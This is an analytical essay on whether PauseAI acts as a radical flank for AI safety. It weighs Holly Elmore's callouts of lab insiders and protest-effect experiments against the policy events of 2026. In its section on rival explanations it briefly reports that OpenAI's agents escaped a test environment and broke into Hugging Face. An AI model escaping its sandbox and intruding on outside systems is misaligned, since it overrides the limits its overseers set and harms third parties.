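Some moderates already treat PauseAI as a radical flank, however it describes its own role. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, asked why people who agree with slowing AI down seem reluctant to associate with PauseAI. PauseAI replied that it had far less money and reach than the Future of Life Institute, and that people like Bengio deliberately keep some distance to protect a middle-ground position. The commenter thought groups like CeSIA and PauseAI complement each other. PauseAI France had publicly challenged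 the claims of a prominent French sceptic of AI risk, which an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult to do.

### The London march and Leicht's warning

PauseAI Global's wariness of general anti-AI sentiment is hard to reconcile with the largest protest it has helped to organise. In late February 2026 PauseAI Global marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with a new British group, Pull the Plug. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and one of its founders also cofounded Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Marchers talked about the water that data centres use, and illustrators complained that AI companies were scraping their work. Fournes told them that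 they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

A coalition of this kind puts people with different worries behind one demand so that the demand looks ordinary, and it does not depend on contrast.

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argued against building a mass movement. He expected reductive messages to capture it, and thought it would "ultimately muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals". He also predicted a negative flank effect, in which reasonable organisations suffer from "association with perceived crackpot protesters". In 2026 he told Transformer that AI safety's best assets were its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He admitted there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone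 else, and said he had no solution. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law.

The march gives Leicht's first worry some support. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly that closed the day. An attendee replied that nobody had converged on anything, because tables of about eight people had listed their concerns and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also objected that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction, although Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction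 than in other grievances, and said the group works to keep its message to politicians on extinction. Still, the official demand in London was a pause, and neither the artists nor the opponents of data centres had replaced it with their own.

### Elmore's callouts

In 2023 Elmore had described the inside and outside games as helping each other. By June 2025 she had lost patience with the insiders. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, she told effective altruists that she was disappointed in them for their fear of going against AI companies, not for "having a different theory of change". In a longer post, *“Influence from within” on AI doesn’t work, so bye bye*, she called herself a fool for having tried to influence people on the industry's "money and glory payroll" and said she would turn instead to "the moral majority who wants to protect the world". A commenter on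 that post noted that her main targets were people who put the chance of AI killing everyone in double digits but still stayed friendly with the labs or took a salary from them, rather than people who wanted to speed AI up.

Elmore dates her "call-out phase" from November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at a large funder of AI safety work, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, and gave his reasons for joining anyway. Elmore publicly called him a sellout. In June 2026 she defended calling people out in two posts, arguing in the first that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

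She gave her fullest defence around the start of July to the podcast host Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira broadly supported her aims but questioned her methods. She said the industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt until it is too late. In her view, polite questions do not work on its employees because they are practised at answering that someone worse would build the technology if they did not. She thought shame might make them reconsider their work, and might also make audiences trust them less. She believed Carlsmith's arrival had reassured other Anthropic employees that they were right to be there.

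Elmore also argued that the inside game had lost its independence, because safety researchers now either work for the companies or need the companies' permission to study their models. She thought the writer of a widely read AI newsletter, who warns of catastrophe, had grown too close to Anthropic, and compared him to a bank regulator whose office is in the bank and whose friends all work there. She said evaluations not tied to any decision can be worse than none, because they give the impression that somebody is in control. Her main example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Its conditional commitments were meant to be the reason to trust the company, and by her account Anthropic had dropped them twice.

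This differs greatly from her 2023 essay, in which she expected outside pressure to make companies eager for independent testing. She also saw a place then for the industry-friendly Good Food Institute, but by the standard she applied in 2026, an AI safety group on similar terms with Anthropic could be called out.

She says the change came about partly because Anthropic went back on its commitments and people who used to deny any connection with the company went to work there. She was also shocked by the cool response in parts of the AI safety community to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warned the public against building superintelligence. She told Shapira that between 60% and 80% of the public supported her group's platform, depending on the question, so she now needed the insiders less.

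Elmore still made the radical flank argument, writing in forum comments that moving the Overton window helps many measures short of a pause and calling PauseAI's approach "a strategy that works at all doses". But she now looked to elected officials to deliver those measures. She moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026, and PauseAI US shifted from protests at company offices to meetings between voters and their representatives. She also welcomed a White House order restricting Anthropic's Fable model, though it fell far short of a pause, and was dismayed that many safety researchers took Anthropic's side.

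### The replies to the callouts

Shapira thought Elmore was right to tell people that joining an AI company might be wrong, but objected to her guessing at their motives in public. Some of the guesses would be mistaken, he said, and people who took offence at them would miss the moral argument. Elmore replied that motives drive what people do, so others should be free to discuss the motives they can reasonably infer. By her account, Yudkowsky also disliked the callouts and objected to a movement punishing people who won't help enforce its line.

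A critic commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post wrote that personal attacks by Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, made it hard for others to work with either PauseAI organisation. The critic added that her targets included people at ARI, a group that lobbies Congress on AI safety. If so, Elmore had called out moderates who were working through elected government, as she recommends.

Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, replied that people who announce on Twitter that they are joining an AI company otherwise receive almost only praise, and that it is worth making the response more sceptical. He said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Another commenter pointed out that this defended the moral claim but did not answer the complaint about personal attacks. A prospective donor was more sympathetic, and thought it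 useful to seriously consider whether one's friends at the labs are complicit, even without concluding that they are. The interviewer who wrote *The moral critic of the AI industry* similarly wondered, after reading Elmore's response to Carlsmith, whether they had been too forgiving.

A contrast effect can occur even if the two groups never speak, but joint letters and shared lobbying require some goodwill, which the critics say the callouts use up. Shapira suggested that insiders could keep the campaigners' respect by joining a company only if it let them say publicly that somebody should stop it. Elmore said she wished people would do that, but Shapira knew of nobody who had obtained such terms.

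## Whether the flank has helped: the evidence up to December 2026

In 2024 Trevor Levin asked for systematic evidence on whether radical proposals help milder ones more than they hurt them. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on animal rights and climate protest. Most of it concerns disruptive tactics, which PauseAI avoids, so it applies more directly to Stop AI.

### Demand and tactics tested separately

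Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose demand and tactics varied, then about a moderate group described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched and held teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

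In the climate experiment, one group's use of radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Willingness to attend one of the moderate group's events or sign its petition rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Radical demands did not significantly raise support. They made people identify more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment, which was larger and had better measures.

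The table shows average support for the moderate group in the climate experiment, grouped by what people had first read about the other group. The AI examples in brackets are rough equivalents.

| | Lawful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate demand** | 68.4 (a group lobbying for licensing) | 73.5 (an imaginary group that blockades a lab until it accepts outside audits) |
| **Radical demand** | 70.2 (PauseAI) | 72.8 (Stop AI, although it does not throw stones) |

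Moving from the licensing lobby to PauseAI adds less than two points, which could easily be chance. In both experiments, the moderate group scored highest when paired with a group that used radical tactics for a moderate demand. If the same is true of AI, a blockade in favour of audits would help moderates more than a lawful march for a pause.

The finding that tactics matter more than demands may not apply to a pause campaign. Simpson and his coauthors suspect that tactics matter more because the public treats actions as better evidence than a mission statement, which a group can polish. Elmore's contrast argument has to work on officials and specialists, and an official who reads policy proposals for a living may pay more attention to the demand. The radical demands in the experiments were also unpopular, whereas a pause has had majority support in several polls. Wanting to end all consumption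 of animals lowered support for the first group by almost two points out of seven, about twice as much as its radical tactics did.

The researchers acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast effect, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, dislike of the radicals might have spread to the moderates. The study also had no opponent trying to convince participants that the two groups were one, as critics of AI safety sometimes do. The effect did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents, which should reassure Elmore, who named partisanship as the biggest danger.

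Dasch and colleagues ran two experiments with smaller samples and got mixed results. In one, on a British university's catering (485 participants), a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the other, on American protests against fracking (455 participants), it lowered support for the radicals instead.

### The motorway protests of November 2022

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a week in which Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, by climbing its gantries. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had the pollster YouGov survey the same people shortly before and after, and 1,415 answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

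That rise in support for Friends of the Earth might have happened without any protest, because the COP27 climate summit opened between the two surveys and filled the news. The researchers therefore looked for a flank effect in the differences between respondents. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more over the fortnight also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. A link that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

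Social Change Lab argues that COP27 does not explain why people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also warmed to Friends of the Earth. If people who followed the news closely had heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and the summit had warmed them to Friends of the Earth, it should also have warmed them to climate policies. Support for those policies rose overall, which the researchers attribute mainly to COP27, but it rose no more, and if anything slightly less, among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. This is a good defence of the flank finding, but an awkward result for anyone who wants a flank to help pass laws, because the benefit to the moderate organisation apparently did not extend to its policies.

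The measure of awareness was also noisy, as about 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up. The survey placed a radical group and a moderate one side by side, which may have increased the contrast between them.

There were also signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who felt a strong connection. This pattern was clear in people's general attitudes but too weak to be significant in the changes over the fortnight, so the protests themselves may not have caused it.

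The study later appeared in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Brent Simpson also led the earlier experiments, so these two positive results come from overlapping teams.

### What disruption costs

Two of Simpson's coauthors had already studied extreme protest in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Blocking highways or vandalising property lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and support for the cause in five. A moderate group might therefore gain support relative to a radical one while support for their shared cause falls.

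More recent experiments on climate protest have had mixed results on that second cost. Nylund and colleagues compared reactions to descriptions of a peaceful rally and a blockade with spray paint, first among 178 Australian students and then among 511 British adults. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the blockade lowered support for the group behind it in both studies. In the British one it also raised concern about climate change and people's intention to act. In Joly's German survey experiment, people disliked mass obstruction, but it did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial in which people read news articles about disruptive environmental protests. Readers were more likely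 to name the environment among the country's top problems and a little more likely to support environmental policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest and most discouraging experiment. A representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers also tested for Simpson's flank effect and found no evidence that a more moderate climate group gained.

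Stop AI should take the French result seriously. PauseAI's marches look more like the study's peaceful comparison protests, so PauseAI probably avoids most of the harm measured there, but also misses most of any benefit from a radical flank.

### Messages about AI

Social Change Lab has since turned to AI. Its director wrote in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, that "virtually no empirical research" existed on mobilising people around AI governance. The group's March 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults compared eleven harms from AI by how willing people were to act after reading about them. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The trial measured action as well as stated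 intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

An American test had a similar result on extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs did much better than in the British trial, sharing first place with harm to children.

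How much poor recruitment matters depends on the campaign's goal. Meindertsma wanted protests to bring in volunteers, and da Rui and Fournes want them to show politicians how many voters care, so a message that recruits badly is a serious handicap for PauseAI. A contrast effect can work with a small group, as long as it is visible. Politicians may also respond differently from the public. ControlAI has used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

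The consultancy Engagious found that the moderate measures may need little help winning public support. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women in its focus groups rated messages about AI moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists six measures, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Participants in the first round supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives mistrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were receptive to the specific measures.

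These projects compared messages. To test the campaigners' claim directly, researchers could use Simpson's design and show some participants PauseAI's demand before asking all of them to rate a licensing bill. Congressional staff would be better participants than the general public, since the public already likes both the pause and the bill.

### Elmore's evidence that the window has moved

In her June 2026 post, Elmore wrote that the idea of a pause was "zooming through the Overton window". She was comparing the present with what the experts in Berkeley had told her roughly three years earlier. She argued that the window had moved, but it is harder to show that her organisation moved it.

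On salience, which the experts had doubted, she wrote that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns. She gave no source for the ranking, which would be a very large change if it is right. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the pollster AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that 8% thought development was too slow. These figures don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Majorities of similar size had backed a six-month pause within two weeks of the 2023 letter, before PauseAI had campaigned, so its campaigning did not create that support. It could have made people care more about a view they already held, or made politicians more willing to voice it.

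She cited Mitt Romney as a sign that extinction risk had become a respectable topic. That week, the former senator and presidential candidate had called it "our highest and most urgent national priority". This looks like the permission to speak that Tegmark wanted in 2023. However, Romney had already written a bill on AI safety in 2024, as Elmore notes, and he is retired and no longer has to win elections. The same statement from a serving senator in a close race would be better evidence.

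Her most dramatic example was the government's action against Anthropic, which she called "a partial pause in one swoop". The Trump administration directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking the models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the shutdown was worldwide and that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The administration lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

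The episode supports Elmore on one point. People had told her that nobody could stop technological progress, but the government took a leading company's best models off the market almost overnight. However, the order restricted who could use finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones, so it was not the pause that PauseAI demands. Its purpose was to keep the models from foreigners, which a government could do while wanting American companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

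Elmore's last example was a former White House AI and crypto czar who had wanted to "let the private sector cook". He had since shared a New York Times opinion piece, with the comment "Yes", that said AI development should stop immediately if the direst warnings from chief executives such as Dario Amodei were true. Someone who thinks the warnings are false could also agree with that, and the comment may have been a jab at Amodei. On its own, the post is very weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

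### Rival explanations

AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and that alone could explain much of what Elmore described. The order against Anthropic is one example, because a government has little reason to keep a model from foreigners unless it thinks the model is powerful.

Later events cannot explain what she saw in June, but they complicate any claim about the rest of the year. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The full extent of the break-in emerged between the two rounds of Engagious' focus groups. The first round's script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second used the story of the break-in instead, and participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering. The consultants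 also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not be the only reason for the difference. Most participants had never heard of the incident, which suggests that by August it had changed few minds on its own. People had to be told about it, and campaigners can do that without acting as a radical flank.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Elmore meant her callouts to make employees reconsider their work, but showing that they influenced these departures would require testimony from the people who left. Whatever their reasons, those people could speak with an insider's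 authority, which protesters do not have.

By December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

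A positive flank effect should produce bills like these, which go well beyond the voluntary commitments of 2023 but stop short of a pause. More capable models and a frightening break-in should produce them too, which makes the effect hard to measure. It would help to know whether sponsors found licensing easier to propose because others were demanding a halt, or whether opponents accepted it to avoid one.

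Anthropic's announcement of 30 November raises the same difficulty for Elmore's leverage argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The 2023 letter had asked every lab to pause for six months. Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay and said no incident had prompted it, though a company worried about its reputation might well make the same gesture. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If public pressure did play a part, this small effect gives some support to the fear in *Aim for conditional pauses* that companies would respond with safety measures that mainly look good.

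PauseAI's own evidence of influence is more modest and concerns direct persuasion. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia described a maths teacher with no connections who emails politicians and sometimes meets them. The director wrote that the teacher seemed to be shifting some of the politicians' thinking on extinction risk, though "way too gradually".
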